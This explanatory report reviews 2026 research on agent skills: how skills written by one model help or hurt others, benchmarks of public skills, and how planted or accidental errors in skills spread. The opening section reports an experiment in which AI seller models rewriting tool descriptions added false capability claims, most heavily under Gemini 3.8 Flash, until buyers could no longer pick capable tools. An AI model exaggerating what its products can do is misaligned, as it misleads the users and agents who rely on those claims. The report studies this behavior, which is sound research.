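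Tang and colleagues tested each pairing of five seller models and two buyer agents on both sites, for a total of 20 markets. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions up to 19 times. In every market, the descriptions ended up listing more kinds of data than the originals. Some of the added claims were false, meaning the tool failed to return that kind of data for most of the products or accounts. On Amazon, the average description started with 0.4 false claims and ended with between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models, and 5.6 under Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

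Under the four more restrained models, buyers did about as well as before. In 11 of those 16 markets, they answered more questions at the end than at the start, because the longer descriptions helped them identify the capable tools. But across all five models, the most capable tool's share of buyers' choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of model and site.

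With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the market stopped working. Sellers copied the most successful descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool was listed first. The share of questions buyers answered fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Between a quarter and two-fifths of buyers' choices were tools that could answer almost no questions.

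In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking these sellers to claim only the data their tools returned, and the sellers then exaggerated only mildly. The more restrained models added few claims that contradicted their own example of the output, but they did not remove the contradicted claims already in the original descriptions.

That weakness may be the part of the experiment most relevant to honest mistakes in skills. A model asked to improve a skill's description could leave a wrong claim in place even when it has evidence against it. Skill authors already misstate what their skills can do. The format lets an author list the tools that a skill may use without asking the user for permission. Of the 770 such lists in Pandey and colleagues' sample, 59% left out something that the skill's files indicated it could do.

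The collapse under Gemini 3.8 Flash is less likely to happen in the same way with skills. The sellers received new results after every round and rewrote their descriptions almost every time, while most skill authors stop revising a skill after a short period. An agent also reads the full instructions after choosing a skill, so it can notice that the description was wrong. People who browse a registry can see the publisher's name and the number of installs, which the buyers in the experiment could not. These signals could steer people away from a weak new skill, or keep them using a popular one that should be replaced.

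In another respect, skills may be more vulnerable to false claims than data tools are. A data tool either returns the price or it doesn't, so a buyer soon discovers a false claim. The user of the backup skill might not discover one until they needed the backup. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show what each tool has returned next to what its seller claims. A registry could likewise show how agents performed with each skill on real tasks.

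## Experiments that give one model's skill to another

Test results shown beside a skill are useful only if they also hold for the user's model. Of seven relevant studies from 2026, some gave one skill to several models, and others had several models write skills for a single model. The same skill often helped one model and hurt another.

### Skills made from a model's own records

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. Six models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family supplied records of practice tasks in five domains. Five of the six also acted as writers, condensing each model's records into a single skill of at most 3,000 characters. The sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, couldn't reliably follow the required format.

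Huang and colleagues had a writer model write each skill from the records of a reader model, which then used the skill on new tasks. They tested all 150 combinations of six readers, five writers and five domains, and averaged three runs of each. In 37 combinations (25%), the reader did worse with the skill than without it.

| Domain | Scores below the no-skill baseline | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
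|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 4 of 30 (13%) | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 4 of 30 (13%) | 3.5 | 14.7 |
| Calling software tools | 5 of 30 (17%) | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Web search | 10 of 30 (33%) | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Household tasks | 14 of 30 (47%) | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation that several of these studies use. Both OpenAI models did better on these tasks with every skill, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the two Qwen models each did worse with four of their five skills.

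Twenty of the 37 losses were smaller than two points, so some are probably due to chance, as are some of the small gains. But the experiment's conditions favored the skills. Each skill drew on its reader's own successes and failures at the same kind of task, which a skill from a public registry would not. The prompt also described the skill as an optional aid and told the reader to use its own judgment.

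Scores also fell when models were given skills they had written themselves, in 5 of 25 cases, compared with 32 of 125 when a different model had written the skill.

How much a skill helped could depend greatly on which model wrote it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a skill from the same records of Qwen3.5-9B's web searches. GPT-5.4's skill raised Qwen's score by 10.7 points, while Gemini's lowered it by 5.7. Models that were good at a task were not always good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the best spreadsheet score of the six models without a skill, but its spreadsheet skills helped the least, by 1.7 points on average. Flash-Lite scored 12 points lower than GPT-5.4 on those tasks but wrote the skills that helped the most, by 5.9 points.

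The records used to write a skill also affected its quality. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write skills from sets of records with different shares of successes and failures. Records containing only failures produced the worst skills in all three domains they tried. The best mix depended on the task. Spreadsheet skills were better when most attempts had succeeded, while household skills were better when most had failed, perhaps because failed attempts revealed which actions the simulation doesn't allow.

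### Choosing a skill by reading it

Huang and colleagues tested how well a model can pick the better of two skills for the same job by reading both, as a user might. They assembled 151 pairs of skills. Two different writers made the skills in each pair from the same reader's records in the same domain, and the skills' effects on the reader's score differed by more than half a point. GPT-5.4 saw both texts and a one-sentence description of the domain, and had to choose the skill that would produce better performance. It voted nine times on each pair, and the majority decided.

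GPT-5.4 picked the more useful skill in 46.4% of pairs, which is no better than chance. When the two skills differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. This figure is less certain because only a minority of pairs had such a large gap, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 tended to pick skills with qualities that went with worse results.

Two spreadsheet skills show how a useful skill can differ from one that merely sounds sensible. GPT-5.4's score rose by 14.7 points when it used a skill written by Flash-Lite, and by 4.3 points when it used one it had written itself. Flash-Lite's skill includes a warning that nothing calculates the result when a program writes a formula into a file, so the agent should calculate the value in Python and write that instead. It also includes an instruction to delete rows from the bottom up, so that the positions of the remaining rows don't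 shift. GPT-5.4's skill contains more general advice, such as "Resolve the contract before coding."

Flash-Lite's advice suits a benchmark that checks the values in certain cells. The same advice could make the skill faulty in an office where people expect a total to update when they change a number. The experiment therefore measures only how useful a skill is on these tests.

Huang and colleagues had a spreadsheet skill rewritten as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and ordinary paragraphs, then tested the versions on six models. No model did significantly better with any one format, but changing the skill's writer made a significant difference for five of the six.

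They then looked for better criteria. GPT-5.4 compared 17 pairs with large gaps, this time knowing which skill had worked better, and drew up seven criteria. Huang and colleagues kept three that agreed well with the results:

- The skill explains why agents fail, not just that they do.
- It gives specific steps for the objects and tools involved.
- It forbids particular actions that are likely to cause harm.

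With these criteria, GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 73.8% of the time. It would probably do worse on new skills, because this figure comes from the same 151 pairs as the 46.4%, and the criteria came from the same experiment's results. Huang and colleagues report no test on fresh pairs. The three chosen criteria were only slightly better than two of the rejected ones, agreeing with the results in 65% to 66% of comparisons versus about 63%.

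Huang and colleagues got better evidence by having the writers produce new skills. They added the three criteria to the writers' instructions and compared the resulting skills with the originals, using three readers in each of three domains. The new skills scored higher in all nine combinations, by 1.55 points on average. The team also tried seven criteria that GPT-5.4 had proposed without seeing any results, including clarity, completeness and good formatting. With those, the average score fell by 0.59 points. Several registries rate skills on similar qualities.

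However, a model could perform worse with an improved skill than with no skill. Qwen3.5-35B scored 57.2 on household tasks without a skill, 53.7 with the original skill and 54.1 with the improved one.

### One skill, several readers

In the main experiment, each model received only skills written from its own records. Huang and colleagues also gave two of the spreadsheet skills to all six models. GPT-5.4-mini had written both, one from the records of GPT-5.4, which did best of the six at these tasks without a skill, and the other from the records of Qwen3.5-9B, which did worst.

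The skill based on GPT-5.4's records raised every model's score, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill based on Qwen3.5-9B's records lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. In the main experiment, that skill had raised Qwen3.5-9B's own score by 3.2 points, so a test on that model would not have revealed the problem.

Two skills are too few to show that strong models' records generally produce better skills, and a larger experiment did not find that they do. In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) made skills from the records of six models, then tested each skill with the other five on four benchmarks. On household tasks, the best skills on average came from the records of Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the smaller models.

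A skill from another model's records lowered the score in 36 of the 120 comparisons (30%) and raised it by more than five points in 42%. In the main experiment, where each model used a skill that had been tested on it, only 5 of 80 scores fell. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable, but the results suggest that testing a skill on one model gives limited protection to users of another.

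The 30% may also be too low, because skills that had failed their test on the source model stayed in the comparison as empty skills, which can't do harm. If 4 of the 24 skills were empty, for example, the 36 losses came from only 100 real comparisons. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote the text of every skill, and the six source models supplied only the records and the test runs, so the experiment also varied less than it might seem to.

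The system in *SKILLREVISE* (2026) starts with a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote for a particular task. An agent tries the skill, and GPT-5.5 revises it up to three times based on what went wrong. To test transfer, the researchers selected 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and gave its final skills to four other models. The table shows how many of the tasks each model solved.

| Reader | No skill | Skill revised for GPT-5.5 | Skill revised for the reader |
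|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

All four models gained, but the conditions were favorable. GPT-5.5 could already do the tasks, and it had refined each skill on the same task that the other models then attempted. The scoring in the last column is also more lenient, because it counts a task as solved if any of up to four versions of the skill succeeded, while each skill from GPT-5.5 was a single fixed version.

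GPT-5.5's untested first drafts gave less consistent results. Across 206 tasks, they helped four of the five models that used them, including GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.7 solved 55 tasks without a skill and 47 with the drafts. Most of its losses were on 70 difficult software tasks, where it solved 23 instead of 32. After the drafts were revised up to three times based on Opus's own failures, it solved 31 of those 70.

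According to *SKILLADAM* (2026), skills developed with GPT-5.5 retained 81.3% of their performance when the smaller GPT-5.4-mini used them. This percentage is the smaller model's score divided by the larger model's, averaged over six benchmarks, so it depends heavily on how good the smaller model is without skills. The ratio was already 78% when neither model had a skill. The gains over the no-skill baseline are more informative. They averaged 23.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 18.9 for GPT-5.4-mini, so most of the benefit carried over.

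The same experiment included skills from an older method, SkillOpt. On household tasks, SkillOpt's skill raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.6 to 87.3 but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1 to 66.4. The researchers ran each task only once, so part of this difference could be due to chance.

### Workarounds and missing abilities

Two explanations for these differences come up repeatedly. A skill may contain a workaround for a weakness of the model that developed it, which hinders a model without that weakness. Or the skill may contain a good procedure that the model receiving it can't carry out.

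*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for both. In their system, a model attempts tasks, keeps notes on what went wrong and repeatedly revises its skills. The system accepts a revision only if it raises the model's score on a separate set of tasks. Tang and colleagues developed skills with several models on five benchmarks, then swapped the skills between models.

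In 49 of 56 comparisons, a model did better with another model's skills than with none. In 23 of the 54 cases where the model also had skills of its own, the borrowed ones were better. Mathematics skills transferred especially well. Those from the small Qwen-3.5-4B raised the much larger Gemma-4-31B's score from 33.9 to 73.1, while Gemma's own skills raised it only to 56.7.

The results were different for spreadsheet skills. The table shows five models' scores without a skill, with skills from the small Qwen model, and with skills from the larger Qwen-3.6-27B.

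| Reader | No skill | Qwen-3.5-4B's skills | Qwen-3.6-27B's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 |

The small model's skills helped the small model, made almost no difference to the next two models, and badly hurt the two strongest. The skills had passed the system's check on the model that developed them, so they would be false-positive skills in a library that offered them to everyone.

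Tang and colleagues identified two causes of the failures. The skills called for single-line Python commands and special rules for converting text, which helped the small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing one complete script for the whole job. The skills also split the inspection of a file into many small steps, so Gemini could reach its action limit before finishing. Without that limit, some of these runs might have finished slowly instead of failing.

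This explanation comes from reading the records of the runs. Deleting the workarounds from the skill and running Gemini again would test it more directly. But the explanation fits the pattern in the table, where the harm grows with the ability of the model reading the skill.

It also complicates the hypothesis in *Skill Transfer* that strong models make up for missing instructions. Strong models may still follow unnecessary instructions, and an author who tests only with a weak model can overlook this.

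The second explanation, that the model reading the skill can't carry out the procedure, fits the results on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Qwen-3.5-4B developed skills that lowered its own average score from 30.2 to 28.5 but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1 to 52.9. According to Tang and colleagues, small models lost track of the detailed search instructions among all the text and went back to their usual way of reading, while the larger model followed them.

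The small model's own loss of 1.7 points is small and could be chance, but the larger model's gain of 10.8 points is less likely to be. An admission test that ran only the small model would probably have rejected skills that were valuable to other users. Such a test can therefore admit skills that harm other models and reject skills that would help them.

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in their records of spreadsheet tasks. With skills, GPT-5.4 more often calculated results in Python and checked what it had written, which it could already do without them. Qwen3.5-9B shifted from simple methods that rewrote the whole table to more careful edits within the original file. These edits preserved the file's structure better but took more steps, and the model often made mistakes in them. It also inspected files more before editing them, and sometimes reasoned at length but still got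 the answer wrong.

A model's size or general ability doesn't determine which skills will help it. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed collection of skills on 13 models, using workplace tasks from six professional roles. On infrastructure tasks, model-written skills raised the share of tasks GPT-5.4 fully solved from 50.0% to 56.3%, but lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's share from 60.0% to 48.7%. GPT-5.4 Mini had done better than GPT-5.4 without a skill, so it had more to lose from a change of method. These results also cover only one role, and the same collection helped GPT-5.4 Mini in other roles. The test gave each model only one call per task and no tools.

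### Other jobs and other agent programs

A skill can also fail with the model it was made for if the job changes. Belikova and colleagues show this with a skill for handling PDF files. They produced two revised versions, one using records from project managers' tasks and the other using records from data scientists' tasks. Each version improved results in its own role, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When they swapped the versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

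A project manager might need a PDF summarized for executives, while a data scientist needs to extract its data for analysis. A description such as "works with PDF files" would match either request, so an agent could load the wrong version of the skill without any sign of a mismatch. This result covers one skill and two roles, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

More varied experience may make a skill less dependent on the model it came from. In another test, Belikova and colleagues compared skills based on one model's records with skills based on records from all the models. Skills from the combined records scored 73.1%, while those from a single model's records scored between 36.0% and 59.4%. The combined set could have helped partly because it included records from the model using the skills, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

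Belikova and colleagues gave five systems that revise skills either narrow or more diverse experience, then measured how much better each system's skills performed than hand-written ones. On new tasks, three systems did better with diverse experience than with narrow experience, and two did worse. Results on practice tasks can be misleading. With narrow experience, one of the five systems, EvoSkill, produced skills that raised the share of checks passed by 14.9 points on the practice tasks but lowered it by 2.7 points on new ones.

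Changing the agent program can matter even when the model stays the same. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four agent programs, all using GPT-5.5. Three of them (Codex, Claude Code and the researchers' own MUSE-Autoskill) wrote skills based on their attempts at 75 tasks. The fourth, Hermes, then used each set of skills on the same tasks.

| Skills given to Hermes | Tasks with a skill | Score on all 75 tasks |
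|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.2% |
| From Codex | 47 | 37.0% |
| From Claude Code | 44 | 46.0% |
| From MUSE-Autoskill | 47 | 51.9% |
| Written by people | 75 | 48.0% |

A task counted as zero if a program had produced no skill for it. MUSE-Autoskill's set had no skill for 28 tasks, but this rule barely lowered Hermes's score because Hermes had nearly always failed those tasks without a skill. On the 47 tasks that had a skill, its score rose from 59.0% to 82.8%.

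The skills came from attempts at the same tasks on which Hermes used them, so they may have contained much of the solution. For a task that involved programming a car's cruise control, MUSE-Autoskill's skill supplied the control equation, advice on adjusting it and the exact file format that the automatic check required. With that skill, Hermes succeeded in 60% of its runs instead of 20%. The experiment shows that one program can use what another has worked out, but it does not measure how much the skills would help with a new task.

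Huang and colleagues also tried some of their spreadsheet skills in Claude Code and Codex. Across 12 combinations of skill and model, the average gain was only 0.4 points. Four scores fell, one by 5.5 points. Results from a simple test program may therefore overstate what a user will gain in a commercial product.

### When a new version of the model arrives

Companies often replace their models, but a skill folder stays the same until somebody edits it. These experiments compare models that differ in size, maker or both, so any conclusions about upgrades are inferred from how skills transfer between different models. Running one unchanged skill on successive versions of the same model would measure the effect of an upgrade most directly.

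Two of these experiments come close. *SKILLADAM* moves skills from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, which is an older version but also a smaller model. Huang and colleagues tested different layouts with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they report results about the layouts, not how much the skill helped each version.

In *WikiSkill*'s spreadsheet tests, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 21.1 with the skills it developed. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 18.1 with those same skills and 50.5 without them. A user who switched from Qwen to Gemini but kept the skills might well conclude that the new model was no better than the old one, without realizing that the skills were lowering its score. The effect of an ordinary upgrade could be much smaller, because successive versions of one model are probably more alike than these two.

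An upgrade can also make a skill more useful. The document-search skills that Qwen-3.5-4B couldn't follow worked well for a larger model in the same family, so a team that had deleted them after testing the smaller model would have lost that benefit. The earlier score doesn't indicate whether a skill will become more or less useful after an upgrade, so the team would have to run the new model with and without it.

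Knowing why each instruction is there would also help. *WikiSkill* keeps a PURPOSE.md file beside each SKILL.md to link the skill to the failures or successful strategies that led to it. With such a record, the owner of the spreadsheet skills could check whether a new model still makes the errors the single-line commands were meant to prevent. The common format doesn't require one, so someone who copies a skill from a registry may be unable to tell a general procedure from a workaround for a model that nobody uses anymore.

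## Experiments that install public skills on real tasks

Models wrote most of the skills in those transfer experiments, often for the experiment itself. Three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) instead test skills that people have published or contributed, and all three compare the results with runs that use no skill. The average gain was 16.6 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on another. The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the skills and tasks.

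### Skills chosen to suit the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work. Each task comes with one to seven skills, and an agent passes only if its work meets every automatic check. The latest results cover 18 configurations, each pairing a model with an agent program. Every configuration attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

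The skills helped most when they supplied specialist knowledge. In one task, agents had to analyze the holdings that hedge funds report to the US financial regulator. Without a skill, every agent failed because it picked the wrong filings or misread the tables. With a skill that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare two quarters, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

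Someone picking a skill from a registry should expect a smaller gain than 16.6 points, because that figure measures how much good skills help on tasks that suit them. Li and colleagues scored public skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average was 6.2 out of 12. The skills they chose for the benchmark came from the top quarter and averaged 10.1. They also asked contributors for tasks that are much easier with the skills, and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Only 87 of 400 submissions passed review. Because of this selection, the result doesn't show how often a public skill helps.

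Researchers disagree about how closely the skills fit the tasks. According to Li and colleagues, contributors wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, and an automatic check rejected any that gave away a solution. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, consider the skills tailored to the tasks. They cite a task about counting flood days. Its three skills together come close to a worked solution, since they explain how to download the water levels, give the exact address of the flood thresholds and provide code for the counting.

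Even with these skills, the average pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs on that task, so most of the drops could be due to chance. But *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found a clearer loss on one of the same tasks, which involves scheduling exams. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in Codex, passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The task allows any method, but the skills recommend integer programming, an exact technique that takes care to set up. In one run, DeepSeek made a mistake in its program and spent the rest of its time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, including one in which it switched to a simpler method after its integer program also failed to finish.

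### When the model writes its own skill

Li and colleagues also tested model-written skills in three configurations. In one session, a model read the task and wrote a skill for it, but was instructed not to solve the task. In a fresh session, a model then attempted the task with only that skill. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Configuration | No skill | Model-written skill | Benchmark's skills |
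|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Wrong instructions explain only part of these losses. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and in at least one case writing the skill took up the effort needed for the task.

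The test also doesn't match how experienced users write skills. In the benchmark's first version, model-written skills had no average benefit. An article republished by the technical publisher O'Reilly describes an engineer's objection that the model wrote its skill before trying the task, while teams usually write one after working through a real job. The engineer got much better results with skills based on debugging sessions. The latest version has the same limitation, because the writer isn't allowed to solve the task. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, where models wrote skills from records of attempts, three-quarters of the combinations did at least as well as the baseline.

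### Public skills with ten tests each

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 98 public software engineering skills from a marketplace's rankings and paired each with a real GitHub repository, fixed at one version. A model then read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks to exercise different parts of it, along with tests for each task. Four configurations attempted every task once with the skill loaded and once without, for 3,920 pairs of runs. The score was the share of tests passed.

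The average score rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In Han and colleagues' statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. But the test uses the usual 5% threshold, so 98 skills with no effect could produce about five such results by chance. The six results are therefore weak evidence that any of the skills had an effect.

Two skills had effects large and consistent enough to take more seriously. Viper-configuration raised the average score from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains in all four configurations. It led agents to use Viper, a standard library that the tasks expected. Without the skill, agents wrote their own replacement in half of the runs, and these replacements often failed the tests. Asyncio-patterns lowered the average from 83.2% to 66.2%, with losses of 16 to 19 points in every configuration.

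In some ways the experiment favored the skills, since each task came from the skill's own content and the agent didn't have to find the skill. But agents already passed about three-quarters of the tests without a skill, which left less room for improvement. Software engineering also had one of the smallest gains of any field in SkillsBench, at 11.6 points, compared with 28.8 for natural science. The near-zero average may therefore not apply to skills in other fields.

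### A sound template in the wrong place

Han and colleagues attribute much of the harm to skills whose ready-made templates override the user's instructions. Their main example is github-actions-templates, a skill for writing workflows, which are files that make GitHub run jobs such as tests automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, went wrong as follows:

1. The task was to add four reusable workflows to a repository of starter files. It gave the exact path for each file, in a folder named `ci/`.
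2. The skill contained a template for almost the same kind of workflow. The template's first line placed the file in `.github/workflows/`, the folder from which GitHub runs a repository's own workflows.
3. The agent copied the location along with the rest of the template. It put the new files in `.github/workflows/ci/` and even changed a reference inside them to match.
4. The tests looked in `ci/` and found nothing there, so 14 of the 16 failed. Without the skill, the agent had used the right folder and passed all 16.

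The same thing happened in two of the skill's other nine tasks, and with Haiku the skill lost 22.8 points on average. In the other three configurations, it made almost no difference on average. Like the rates in the Syracuse budget skill, the template's location is correct in one setting, a project's own workflows, but wrong in another.

Missing or misplaced files were common among the worst results. In 118 pairs, the score was at least 50 points lower with the skill. In 39 of these pairs, the tests reported missing or misplaced files in the run with the skill but not in the run without it.

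This experiment can't show how much harm outdated advice does, because each repository stayed at one version. Most evaluations of skills use a fixed snapshot like this, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* points out. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) describes one way old advice could cause trouble: a skill's instructions about which software to install can change the environment where the agent does the rest of the job.

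### Finding a skill among 34,000

In practice, an agent often has to find a suitable skill before using it. Liu and colleagues made 84 SkillsBench tasks progressively more realistic in this respect. They collected 34,198 public skills and gave agents tools to search them by keyword and meaning. In the search conditions, each agent kept the five skills it judged best. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

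| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| The benchmark's skills, to load or ignore | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| A search of the public skills plus the benchmark's | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| A search of the public skills only | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

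Opus gained 20 points when it had to load the right skills, but only 3 points when it searched the public ones. It lost most of the 20-point gain even when the right skills were still available. When it could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of the benchmark's skills in only 49% of runs. Adding unrelated skills to the folder reduced that share to 31%, and the pass rate fell to 43.5%. Searching lowered the gain further because even the best search method placed only about two-thirds of the benchmark's skills among its top five results. These losses came from failures to find or choose skills rather than from faults in the skills.

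Kimi, by contrast, lost only 5 points while the benchmark's skills were still in the collection, but nearly 14 more when Liu and colleagues removed them. Kimi was better than Opus at using the right skills when they were available, so removing them lowered its score more. Opus loaded a skill in only 16% of runs in the final search condition, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen.

Kimi and Qwen both scored below their baselines, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. The drops are too small to establish this, at about five of Kimi's 252 runs and two of Qwen's. They also don't show that the public skills were faulty, since a skill can work well for its own purpose and still be useless for these tasks.

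Cheng and colleagues compared the skills more directly by removing the agent's search. In 23 tasks that each come with a single skill, they replaced that skill with one from a marketplace and told the agent to use the replacement. The candidates came from 37,596 skills with at least 100 downloads each, and a model ranked the candidates by relevance. The table shows pass rates with the top-ranked candidate.

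| Configuration | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Marketplace skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 14.5 |

The marketplace skill provided a little under half of the benchmark skill's benefit for GPT-5.5 and nearly three-quarters for DeepSeek. Qwen did worse with the marketplace skill than with no skill, but the difference was only two runs out of 69.

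A relevant skill may still leave out the hard part of a task. One task involved cleaning up laboratory results recorded in different units. The top-ranked skill converts medical units, but only if the user already knows each value's unit, and working that out was part of the task. The second-ranked skill has guidance for standardizing units, handling incomplete rows and spotting implausible values. When Cheng and colleagues reranked the candidates by how many required steps each supported, three or four more of the 69 runs in each configuration passed with the new top choices.

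Public skills did somewhat better in Liu and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 programming and system administration tasks not designed around skills. Searching the public collection raised Opus's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell slightly, from 44.7% to 44.2%. All three scored higher than with search alone when they first attempted the task and then rewrote the skills they had found, with Opus reaching 65.5%. Part of this gain may come from the practice attempt itself.

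Pass rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, even when they all use SkillsBench. The current set of 87 tasks shares only 79 with an earlier set of 86, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), and some of the shared tasks have changed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design that researchers at Oxford published in November, would use a single experiment to compare an agent with no skill, one given a chosen skill and one that picks its own. It would also test whether an agent's memory of earlier work changes the result.

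### Do agents notice a mistake?

*SkillAlchemy* (2026) studied honest mistakes more directly, by planting them in the material that a model reads before it writes a skill. For each of four tasks, the researchers added a document recommending a procedure that conflicted with the correct one. Anthropic's tool for writing skills turned this bad advice into an instruction in three of the four skills, and OpenAI's did so in two. Agents then used each skill five times. With Anthropic's tool, they succeeded in 6 of 20 runs, down from 14 when the skills were written without the extra document. With OpenAI's, successes fell from 13 to 8. Four tasks are too few for a precise rate, but both tools often failed to filter out the mistake, and the agents often failed to recover from it.

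*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) gave faulty skills to a team of agents that answered questions about long conversations. One skill limited the first agent to a single one-word search and two lines of evidence. When asked for a dog's name, this agent found where the speaker mentioned the dog but not where they gave its name, so the second agent answered that the name wasn't mentioned. One revision method merged the faulty skill with a better one, and the team then gave the right name, Luna. Another method merged the same skills but kept the one-word search. This single case shows that a revision can preserve a mistake even when a better instruction is available.

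A similar mistake arose by accident in SkillsBench. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, a model-written skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters and included a script to convert them. Both agents that used the skill ran the script, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's own skill warns against this assumption. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading too, so the right answer was less clear than it first seemed, but neither agent noticed any doubt about the units.

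Stronger models seem better at working around errors. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) examined 575 skills from community sources and benchmarks. The researchers confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand, affecting more than 64% of the skills. Agents using the affected skills saw the inconsistent text in nearly every run. Weaker models often followed it and carried the error into their results, while stronger ones tended to limit the damage. This supports Lan and colleagues' idea that strong models silently make up for a skill's defects.

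Even a strong model needs some sign that something is wrong. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) labeled what went wrong in agents' runs with and without skills. With skills, problems with the software environment fell from 5.3% of the labels to 0.2%, but cases where an agent checked its work without running it barely changed, from 12.5% to 11.7%. An agent that doesn't run its work won't see the errors that would reveal a bad instruction.

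### What an average hides

A collection of skills can help slightly on average while some of its skills do real harm. Suppose that, of 98 skills, ten raise the score by 8 points each, eight lower it by 6 points each and the rest do nothing. The average gain is

(10 × 8 − 8 × 6) / 98 ≈ 0.33 points

Han and colleagues measured almost exactly this average. They can't tell from their data whether the real mixture looks like this, because ten tasks are too few to detect most effects of that size. They caution that "no detectable effect" does not mean no effect.

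The test can miss even serious harm. It did not classify github-actions-templates as harmful, even with Haiku, which did 22.8 points worse with the skill, because the loss came from only three of the ten tasks. If a skill with no real effect happened to change three results, all three would go in the same direction 25% of the time, far above the 5% threshold.

The number of tasks needed to tell a harmless skill from a slightly harmful one is roughly

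n = 6.2 × (T² + R²/r) / L²

L is the average loss to detect, in points, and each task is run r times with the skill and r times without it. T is the standard deviation of the skill's true effect across tasks. R is the standard deviation, due to chance, of the difference between one run with the skill and one without. The factor 6.2 corresponds to a 5% chance of calling a harmless skill harmful and a 20% chance of missing a harmful one.

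The spread of results in SWE-Skills-Bench suggests that T² + R² is very roughly 400, or a standard deviation of about 20 points. Han and colleagues ran each task once with the skill and once without it, so their results can't separate T from R. The table assumes that T² and R² each make up half of the total.

| Average loss | Tasks needed, one run each way | Total runs | Tasks needed, five runs each way | Total runs |
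|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 50 | 15 | 150 |
| 5 points | 100 | 200 | 60 | 600 |
| 2 points | 620 | 1,240 | 370 | 3,700 |
| 1 point | 2,470 | 4,940 | 1,480 | 14,800 |

Detecting a loss of 2 points would thus take about 620 different tasks, and the result would cover only one model in one agent program. Repeating each task five times cuts the number of tasks by 40% but triples the total number of runs, so adding new tasks is better when they are available. With ten tasks and one run each way, a tester could reliably detect only losses of about 16 points or more.

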